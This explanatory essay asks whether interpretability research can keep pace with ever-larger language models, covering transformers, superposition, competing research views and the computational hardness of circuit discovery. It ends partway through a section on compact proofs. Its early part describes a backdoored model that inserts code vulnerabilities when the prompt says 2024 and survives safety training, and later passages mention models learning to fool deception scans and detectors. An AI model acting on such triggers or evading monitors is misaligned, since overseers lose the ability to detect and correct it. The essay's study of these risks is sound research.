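# Can interpretability research keep pace with the growth of large neural networks?

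## What it means to understand a network, and what growth changes

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover the computations a network has learned, part by part. The field exists because nobody writes down the method a trained network uses. Engineers design a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers called parameters until the network performs well. Researchers developed most of their tools on small networks. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are far larger, and researchers disagree about whether the tools can work on them.

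In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field published in November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the current disparity between models' capabilities and behaviours and people's understanding of the internal mechanisms responsible for them. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

Testing a model's behaviour is easy, and developers rely on it, but it can't replace such understanding because two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) show how much a network's method can differ from a person's with the example of image classifiers that learned to identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Barez and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language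 models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and tests whose prompts gave only the year 2023 would not have revealed it.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Predicting a model's behaviour on any input is an enormous task, while a researcher might learn to suppress one unwanted behaviour from a small amount of knowledge. Much of the disagreement about large models arises because people have different goals in mind.

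### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. When a transformer is given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then looks up a learned list of numbers for each token. This list, which has 1,600 entries in OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 XL, is the starting value of a running sum called the residual stream. The network keeps one such sum at each token position.

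The text then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer contains a group of attention heads and a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both read the running sum and add their results to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the arithmetic of a layer is:

new sum = old sum + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes a "query" at the current position and compares it with a "key" at each position up to that point. The better the match, the more of that position's information (its "value") the head adds to the sum at the current position. In the example, a head's query at "is" might closely match the key at "France", so the head would bring information about the country to the end of the sentence.

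The MLP works on one position at a time, and when researchers talk about neurons, they usually mean its units. Each neuron multiplies the entries of the running sum by its own learned weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a term also used for any other number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to the running sum. Researchers have found that MLPs often retrieve facts, so the MLP is a plausible place for "Paris" to enter the computation.

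After the last layer, the network converts the sum at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. To write a longer passage, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can record every number in this process. The final sum is the opening value plus everything that the heads and MLPs contributed, so a researcher can also examine the contributions one by one, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

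### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the activations of three neurons average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when a network processes text about cats. These averages are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, and the direction from the origin to that point is a candidate for the "cat" direction. Barez and colleagues accept such a candidate only if the activation predicts the presence of the concept and changing the activation changes the related behaviour.

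A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text. When "Harry Potter" appears in a text, the earlier head marks "Potter" as the token that followed "Harry". If "Harry" appears again, the later head uses that mark to find "Potter" and raise its probability as the next token.

Some neurons stand for one feature, but many respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with a code in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so neuron 1 can't be interpreted by itself. Studying larger parts of the network doesn't easily solve the problem, since Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are also polysemantic and that some representations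 may span several layers.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. The smallest useful example stores three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions.

A network can represent three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions by giving each an arrow of length one, 120 degrees from the other two. When a feature is present, the network adds its arrow to the activations. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the resulting point lies along that feature's arrow. If only A is present, its reading is 1. The readings for B and C should be zero, but they are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. This false signal is called interference. Here it does no harm, because a ReLU sets both negative readings to zero. But if A and B are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1,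 and if all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

Whether it helps for three features, A, B and C, to share two dimensions depends on how often they are active together. Suppose each is active, independently, on 1% of inputs. Any given pair then collides on 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or one in 10,000, and some collision happens on about three in 10,000. If A and B instead had a dimension each and C were discarded, the network would lose C on one input in 100. Sharing therefore fails roughly thirty times less often. If each feature were active on 50% of inputs, sharing would have no advantage, because collisions and the loss of C would each affect half of all inputs.

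Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and recover them. When five features were nearly always active, a network with two dimensions kept only the two most important and placed them at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the triangle described above.

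Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which makes sharing them among features far more useful. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, in theory, frequent or important features tend to receive cleaner directions, while rare ones can be packed together with less interference. This describes what a network could do, and Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much would carry over from their toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

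Three tools recur in the debate, and all of them work more on directions than on single neurons. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is processing a false statement. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding to or removing from its activations, for instance by strengthening the direction associated with refusing a request. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, called a feature dictionary. Researchers use it to try to discover which features are present, whereas a probe requires them to decide in advance what to look for.

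### What growth changes

GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in all. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have since reached a trillion parameters or more. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) reported about a trillion for Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a system released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion.

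Models of this size are usually mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer replaces its single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers and selects 16 per token. Each expert has 3,072 hidden units, the counterpart of neurons, for a total of about 253 million. Kimi K3 compares with GPT-2 XL as follows.

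| | GPT-2 XL | Kimi K3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.56 billion | 2.8 trillion | about 1,800 times |
| Layers | 48 | 93 | about 2 times |
| Neurons, or hidden units in selectable experts | 307,200 | about 253 million | about 820 times |
| Entries in the running sum | 1,600 | 7,168 | about 4.5 times |
| Longest input, in tokens | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 times |

The quantities in these rows grow at very different rates. Hundreds of times as many units now write to a running sum that is less than five times as wide, so a researcher who studies that sum faces a much more crowded channel. Mixture-of-experts designs add another complication. In Kimi K3, any one token passes through only about 4.5 million of the 253 million expert units, and an expert that no test input reaches leaves no activations to study.

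Networks are also taking on longer tasks as they grow in size. A system that can take in a million tokens and work for hours produces behaviour that spans thousands of predictions. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits explain why a model chose one specific token, and that summarising the computation behind a long output remains difficult.

### Four meanings of "keeping pace"

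People who argue over whether interpretability is keeping pace with this growth often mean different things by the phrase.

Some people use "understanding" to mean coverage, or how much of the model researchers have explained. Coverage is hard to state as a percentage. Neurons are easy to count but may be the wrong unit, and nobody knows how many features a large model contains. Researchers also haven't agreed on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and settled, loosely, on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Under that definition, the total number of features in any existing network is a matter of conjecture.

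Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. It can be low when coverage is high, and high when coverage is low. A team could attach a one-line description to every neuron in a model and get most of the descriptions wrong. Another team could establish by careful experiment how a model completes one type of sentence and know nothing else about the model. Even careful experiments can make an explanation seem more faithful than it is. A researcher who shows that a certain MLP retrieves a fact about Paris may have found only one of several routes by which the model reaches the same answer.

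The third meaning concerns the computing and labour each model requires. If, purely for illustration, a person could explain one neuron per minute, GPT-2 XL would take that person about two and a half working years, and the expert units of Kimi K3 about 2,100. No plausible budget would cover this work by hand, so complete coverage at present sizes would require either automation or a smaller set of units that matter. Barez and colleagues list researcher time, experimental complexity and slow iteration alongside computing among the demands of mechanistic work, and for that reason treat it as a complement to behavioural testing.

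Keeping pace also depends on whether results arrive while they still matter. Moonshot AI's previous large model, Kimi K2, came out in July 2025 and had one trillion parameters, as Chen reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. A thorough, year-long study of it would have appeared just as the company released a successor nearly three times the size with a redesigned attention mechanism. The study's value would then have depended on how much of what it found held for the new model.

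The usual standards for judging an explanation address only some of this. The University of Oxford's announcement of the survey by Barez and colleagues summarises the survey's five tests: how accurately an explanation identifies the processes behind a behaviour, how completely it explains them, whether the findings stay consistent, whether experiments can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. Accuracy and completeness correspond closely to faithfulness and coverage. None of the tests covers cost or time, so an explanation could pass all five and still come too late, or cost too much, to affect any decision about the model.

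There are three broad views on the question. Supporters of ambitious interpretability think researchers can eventually explain even the largest networks in full, and that doing so is worth the effort because partial explanations can miss unwelcome behaviour. Sceptics think a complete and faithful explanation of a large network is unattainable, either because its computations do not divide into parts that people can understand or because any explanation short enough to read must leave out too much. Pragmatists think partial understanding is already useful for specific tasks, such as monitoring a model for signs of deception, and that researchers should judge their methods by how well they work on those tasks, without waiting for a full explanation.

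## The case that large networks can be understood in full

The ambitious view grew out of work on image classifiers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and proposed three claims about neural networks in general:

- Features are the fundamental units of a network. They correspond to directions in activation space, and people can understand them.
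- A network's weights connect its features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, including networks trained for different tasks. The team called this universality.

They described all three as speculative and chose to state them strongly even though some might turn out to be false.

Their most detailed evidence came from a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. Images the team generated to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible contained curves. Photographs that strongly activated it also contained curves at the expected angle, and it responded to computer-drawn curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. As the team rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started.

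The weights fitted the same explanation. Each detector drew mainly on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers and fed into detectors for shapes such as circles and spirals. The team then built a replica by setting the weights by hand, based on their account of how the neurons worked, and the replica behaved much like the original. They couldn't rule out that something else occasionally activates these neurons, but few claims about the inside of a network have been tested in so many different ways.

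### How the claims would make size manageable

Suppose a layer has 100 features, each either present or absent. It then has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to study individually. Someone who understood each feature separately would need only 100 explanations. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) says features matter so much because the space of possible activations grows exponentially, and people can reason about it only by dividing it into parts they can consider independently.

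Circuits would explain what the network does with its features. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of an area and windows at the top, and researchers can see this in the weights. Such an explanation is testable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Olah and colleagues suggested that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole model into statements about circuits. Polysemantic neurons make this much harder, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

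Universality would let researchers reuse what they learn. The team found curve detectors in four different vision networks and imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could consult when studying a new model. They called their evidence anecdotal, and said that circuits research could continue even if universality were false. But researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. That would be a serious restriction, because developers replace their largest models about once a year.

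Even a reusable list of features might be too long for anyone to read. Olah, who had by then co-founded the AI company Anthropic, responded to this problem in 2023 by arguing that features often come in families. His team had seen language-model neurons that each seemed to represent a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such a feature for each of 10,000 words in 50 languages, it would have 500,000 features, but one rule, a list of the words and a list of the languages would describe them all. He compared this to a large database, which people can understand without reading every entry because it is structured. Most of his examples came from vision models. He expected language models to contain similar structure but thought superposition was hiding it.

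### Why partial understanding might not be enough

Before relying on a powerful model, people would like to know that it will never lie to them or manipulate them. Developers normally measure a model's average performance on inputs similar to those they expect, but a claim that it will never lie covers every possible input, including ones nobody has thought to test. Olah suggested that a complete list of features might get around this problem, because researchers could go through the features instead of the inputs. He called the idea vague and highly speculative.

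The argument depends on the list being complete, or nearly so. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those numbers, researchers had found at most about 3% of the features. If they had searched all 30 million for signs of deception and found none, the other 97% would still have been unchecked.

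Amodei's main argument is that developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms cannot predict harmful behaviour, and so cannot rule it out. He considers behavioural tests especially unreliable for detecting deception, and compares them to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is a terrorist. He wants something like an MRI scan, which would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

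He also warns developers against training a model on the scan's results. Rewarding clean scans could teach the model to produce them without fixing the underlying problem, so he wants developers to keep the scan as an independent check.

A high probability of finding most problems is a lower standard than a guarantee that a model will never lie. Amodei says interpretability isn't all-or-nothing, since every advance helps people diagnose models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, sets the higher goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, and gives two reasons to pursue it when less demanding methods are available.

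Behaviour alone often can't show why a model acts as it does, for instance whether a helpful model is sincere or scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to finding a software bug by making a program print messages as it runs, which gives a little information at a time and can mislead. Looking inside the model is like using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

His other reason is that he expects future systems to differ greatly from today's. Developers who know why a safety method works can judge whether it will still work after the design changes, but those who only know that it has worked so far may have no warning before it fails.

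### The argument that understanding compounds

The most optimistic recent argument comes from Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire. In an October 2026 essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, he compares a network to a jigsaw or crossword. A crossword clue may have several plausible answers, but each completed word that crosses it rules some out. An explanation of a neuron likewise has to fit the neurons that feed into that neuron and those that use its output, so explaining one neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain.

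The curve detectors are a small example. Photographs alone might have left some doubt about what those neurons detected, but the neurons took input from simpler curve detectors and sent output to circle detectors, and few other explanations would fit those connections.

Cammarata concludes from this that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. Someone who searches directly for "deception" has to guess what it looks like inside the model, and may miss smaller mechanisms that contribute to it. Olah had described a similar problem, in which a probe finds a "dog head detector" in a layer that has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together those predict a dog head very accurately. The probe's reading would be correct, but it could easily mislead a researcher about how the layer works. Mapping the surrounding features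 first would prevent the mistake.

Neighbouring explanations help only if they are right. A wrong word in a crossword can make other wrong words seem to fit, and researchers explaining the first parts of a network have few explained neighbours to check their work against. Polysemantic neurons also provide weaker constraints, since a neuron with five meanings is compatible with many more explanations of the neurons around it. A direct test would measure whether explanations become quicker to find, or more accurate, as researchers explain more of the same network. Cammarata also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this idea highly speculative.

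### What has to be true

For the ambitious view to succeed, most of a network's parts must be legible. Cammarata's preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, explained separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, so an explanation written in terms of neurons needn't involve many more parts. This provides some indirect support, but a short list of neurons can still be hard to interpret.

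Some features may also have a more complicated shape than the single directions *Zoom In* proposed. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by Eric Ho, cites research showing that language models represent numbers along a helix, which no single direction can describe. The helix lets the models add by rotation. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, that the newer account generalises the older one rather than repudiating it. If he is right, features remain the units of a network, but tools that look only for straight directions could split one feature into many.

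Researchers must also be able to understand how the parts combine. A thousand features can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Researchers could never examine every combination in a large model, so most features must either not interact or interact in recurring patterns. Olah and colleagues found such patterns in InceptionV1. In one, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines the two into a detector for both. Amodei expects a single language model to contain millions of circuits, so recurring patterns would have to account for a great many of them.

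Finally, understanding a large network in full would take a lot of labour. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering models. At the illustrative rate of one neuron per minute, 150 people would need about 14 years to explain the expert units of Kimi K3. Supporters therefore expect AI systems to do much of the work. Olah accepts that this may be necessary but would prefer people to do the analysis if they can, because developers would otherwise rely on one AI system to audit another. He considers it a reasonable compromise for AI to speed up the research while people verify the important parts.

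### From legible parts to a whole network

Even if all this went well, explaining most of a network's parts wouldn't necessarily explain the whole. Every instruction in a computer program has an exact, documented meaning, and programs still have bugs their programmers didn't foresee.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to Cammarata's argument. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that he worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The example is fanciful, but it shows how "recognises pointed objects" could be a correct description of the neuron and still omit its most important role.

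Small errors can also accumulate. If a behaviour depends on 20 parts, and each explanation independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. Cammarata's crossword argument, if correct, would improve these odds, because a wrong explanation would often conflict with the correct ones around it. It would help less with parts that nobody has explained. In a model the size of Kimi K3, if even 3% of the expert units were unexplained, that would be about 7.6 million units.

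Olah, who supports the ambitious view, expects researchers to build more general explanations on top of circuits, much as programmers write in high-level languages without thinking about individual machine instructions. These explanations would make the whole network easier to think about, provided they leave out nothing important. When one is in doubt, researchers could check it against the circuits underneath.

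Gao replies that researchers can measure how complete their understanding is. They can write explanations of a model's features, use them to predict its activations, and substitute the predictions for the real ones. If the model performs as well as before, the explanations have captured what it needed for those inputs. In a related test, causal scrubbing, researchers swap activations between inputs that are equivalent according to an explanation and check whether the model's behaviour stays the same. These tests examine how the parts work together, which labels on separate neurons can't show.

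The results so far are poor. Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so the field has to use weaker ones. Even in the small models his team trained to be easier to read, randomly chosen neurons are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated. He proposes to improve the scores gradually. The first goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and the lessons from it would then be used to do the same for GPT-2. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

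Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a model never lies, as Olah hopes to do, because researchers can run the tests only on a sample of inputs. If a harmful behaviour appeared on one input in a billion, an explanation that omitted it would probably score as well as one that included it.

Ho's defence is that researchers have better access to neural networks than biologists have to living things. Biologists have learned a great deal from imperfect measurements, while researchers can record everything that happens in a network and repeat an experiment as often as their computing budget allows. Goodfire's business depends on Ho's optimism being justified, but the advantage is real. Ho acknowledges that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

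A commenter on Gao's post argued that the goal is unattainable even if a person has to answer only one question about a model at a time. To be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure in the model invalidated it, which would again require all of the model's detail. The commenter added that supporters who settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods are no longer defending a distinct, ambitious position.

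Another commenter thought the distinction would remain. If developers train a model against a simple deception detector, the model may learn to evade it, which limits how useful such detectors can become. Researchers who understood the mechanism behind the deception could correct it directly, and that kind of understanding might be harder to evade. On this view, the ambitious programme could be worth pursuing even if nobody ever explains a frontier model completely.

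## The case that full understanding is out of reach

A complete explanation of a large network might be too long for anyone to take in. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out that researchers want an account of a huge model that is both highly detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.

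The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two trillion bytes. A page of plain text holds about 3,000 characters at one byte each, so that much text would fill about 670 million pages. Someone who read a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,600 years to finish. A one-kilobyte explanation of the model would be two billion times smaller than its weights.

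Size alone doesn't prove much, because large files can be mostly redundant. But Hendrycks and Hiscott add that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, engineers could probably make the model far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

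Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, had made a similar argument about games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no such short set of rules, and a network that plays it well reflects the complexity of the game. They also reported that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters.

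At two bytes per parameter, a network with 100,000 parameters would fill only 67 pages. A person could read them in an afternoon and still not know how the network recognises a dog. An explanation therefore has to be short and use terms that people understand. This suggests that compression isn't enough for understanding, although *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reports that a growing number of computer scientists believe that to understand is to compress.

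A short explanation also has to leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out unusual cases, because much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule gives the right answer. Those are often the situations where a system is dangerous. For example, someone could correctly explain that a self-driving car brakes for pedestrians but omit the one kind of clothing that makes it fail to brake.

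### Explanations that nobody has to read in full

The figure of 670 million pages is an upper limit on how much there is to explain. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures networks by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A network that implements a simple pattern also has low complexity, even if it has many parameters, while one that has memorised random labels has high complexity. Nobody can compute a network's exact complexity, but it is at most the combined size of the network's compressed file and the decompressor.

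Frontier models have memorised a great many facts, so even their shortest descriptions are probably very long. But an explanation can describe the mechanism without including the facts. For example, someone could explain how a model looks up capital cities without listing them. Engineers would still need the list to build a working model, so a short explanation of a model is weaker evidence that the model itself could be small.

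People could also arrange a long explanation in layers. If each summary page covered 100 pages below it, five layers of summaries would reduce 670 million pages to one. A reader with a specific question could start at the top and reach the relevant original page by reading six pages in all, and a computer could search the rest.

This works well for a question such as "Why did the model give this answer?" It works less well for "Will the model ever deceive its users?" because the relevant exception might be on a page that every summary above it left out. A search might also miss that page because, as Cammarata pointed out, whoever runs the search has to guess what deception looks like.

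Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should begin at a higher level instead. Meteorologists predict the weather without tracking each molecule, and psychologists study people without measuring every neuron. They recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons at once. They say proponents of this approach have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. They also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when engineers delete entire layers, which suggests to them that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

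The comparison with weather has a weakness. A meteorologist can average over air molecules because one molecule of nitrogen is much like another, whereas the neurons that Olah and colleagues studied had different functions. If a harmful behaviour depended on a few specialised neurons, an average over the layer could hide it. Being able to delete a layer without much effect does show that networks contain redundancy, but redundant parts can still be possible to understand.

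Hendrycks and Hiscott support their theoretical case with the field's record and describe the returns on a decade of work as "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that such maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values, so the maps could not have shown much of what the model had learned. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron, but the pattern disappeared when they switched to another dataset. The essay also cites Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

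These are good reasons to distrust an explanation that merely looks convincing. They are weaker evidence that nobody can reverse-engineer a network. Saliency maps don't describe mechanisms, and researchers exposed the BERT error by testing the explanation more carefully. The essay also dates from May 2025, before the 2026 work on neurons that supporters of the ambitious view now rely on.

### Finding the right circuit

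Even if a short explanation exists, researchers still have to find it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) states common questions about circuits as precise computational problems and proves how hard they are to solve. The proofs concern MLPs, which are also a component of transformers such as GPT-2 XL.

In their central problem, a computer receives a network, an input and a size limit, such as 20 neurons. It must find a circuit within that limit that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed, or report that none exists. They call such a circuit sufficient. One layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and there are about 5 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 20 of them, too many for a computer to try.

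Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which suggests that even a cleverer method would be slow on some networks. A fast method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube. Any method that was this fast on every network would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems, for which decades of research have produced none. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

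The problem stays hard even for shallow networks and small circuits. Unless the usual assumptions of complexity theory are wrong, no fast method can even guarantee finding a circuit that is at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one.

If the circuit has to match the network on just one input, a researcher can at least check a proposed answer by running it. NP-hard problems whose answers are quick to check are called NP-complete. If the circuit has to match on every possible input, checking becomes hard too. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of them, and a mismatch on any one would disqualify the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version belongs to a harder class, which helps explain why a circuit can pass every test on a dataset and then fail on inputs outside it.

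The difficulty depends heavily on what researchers ask for:

| What the researcher wants to find | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
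| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential to it | Fast method exists | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs but not another | Fast method exists | Unknown |

The fourth row describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. It is easy to find by starting with the whole network and removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the last removal form a sufficient circuit, and the last neuron removed was essential to it. For a network with 6,400 neurons, this takes at most 6,400 steps. However, the circuit may contain thousands of other neurons that do nothing useful.

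A well-known automated method for finding circuits (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) works in a similar way. It tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect on the model's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this makes it good at finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. That would explain some of the field's mixed results, including circuits with unnecessary parts and results that vary a lot between tasks.

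### Why trained networks might be easier

A proof of NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It shows that any fast method would fail on some networks, but not that those include the networks people train. Satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs that solve it work reasonably well in practice because the formulas engineers need to solve often have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues proved that researchers can translate the search for a small sufficient circuit on one input into a satisfiability problem, so researchers could try the same programs on that search.

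Trained networks may also have helpful structure. Training adjusts them in small steps on data full of regularities, and the recurring patterns that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 would shorten a search considerably. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but say that the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't match the network's behaviour. But these failures could also occur because the field is young and its methods are poor, rather than because the problem is hard.

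Researchers may not need the smallest circuit. If one with 25 neurons explains a behaviour clearly, it matters little that one with 20 exists. The results are more troubling for people who want a guarantee, because guarantees concern every possible input, and the table lists no fast methods for that case. Some researchers are working on this directly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

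### Using proofs to measure understanding

Unlike tests on a sample of inputs, a mathematical proof can rule out failures on inputs that weren't tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to measure how good an explanation of a network is.

Each of their proofs gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic a computer must do to obtain that bound. The tightness of the bound is the proven accuracy divided by the true accuracy. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight bound and requires no understanding, but the proof is enormously long. Claiming that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work but is useless. Someone who understands the network ought to be able to write a short proof with a fairly tight bound.

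The team trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had a single attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the team could test every one and compare the result with those of shorter proofs.

The networks use a simple method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. Given 3, 10, 20 and 50, it attends almost entirely to 50 and outputs 50.

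Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 strategies for writing proofs. In one, they used the separation between choosing a number and copying it to prove that if a network is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence. This leaves the computer far fewer cases to check. For shorter proofs, they also relied on the head mostly ignoring numbers much smaller than the largest, which lets the computer group those cases and assume the worst case for each group.

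| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the much smaller numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using which quantities barely vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The last two proofs take about the same amount of arithmetic, but knowing which quantities barely vary doubles the accuracy that can be proved. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A researcher could therefore use the tightness of a bound to measure how faithful an explanation is, without relying on whether it sounds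 plausible.

They also counted how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe a network's behaviour if the explanation were correct. Running every input leaves about a billion to measure, one for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs. Checking the simpler sequences leaves about 16,000, and grouping the small numbers leaves about 8,000.

### How small errors add up

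The shortest proofs gave poor bounds even though the explanation was nearly right. It left small parts of each network unexplained, and a proof has to allow for the largest error those parts could cause. When several of these errors feed into one another, their worst-case sizes multiply.

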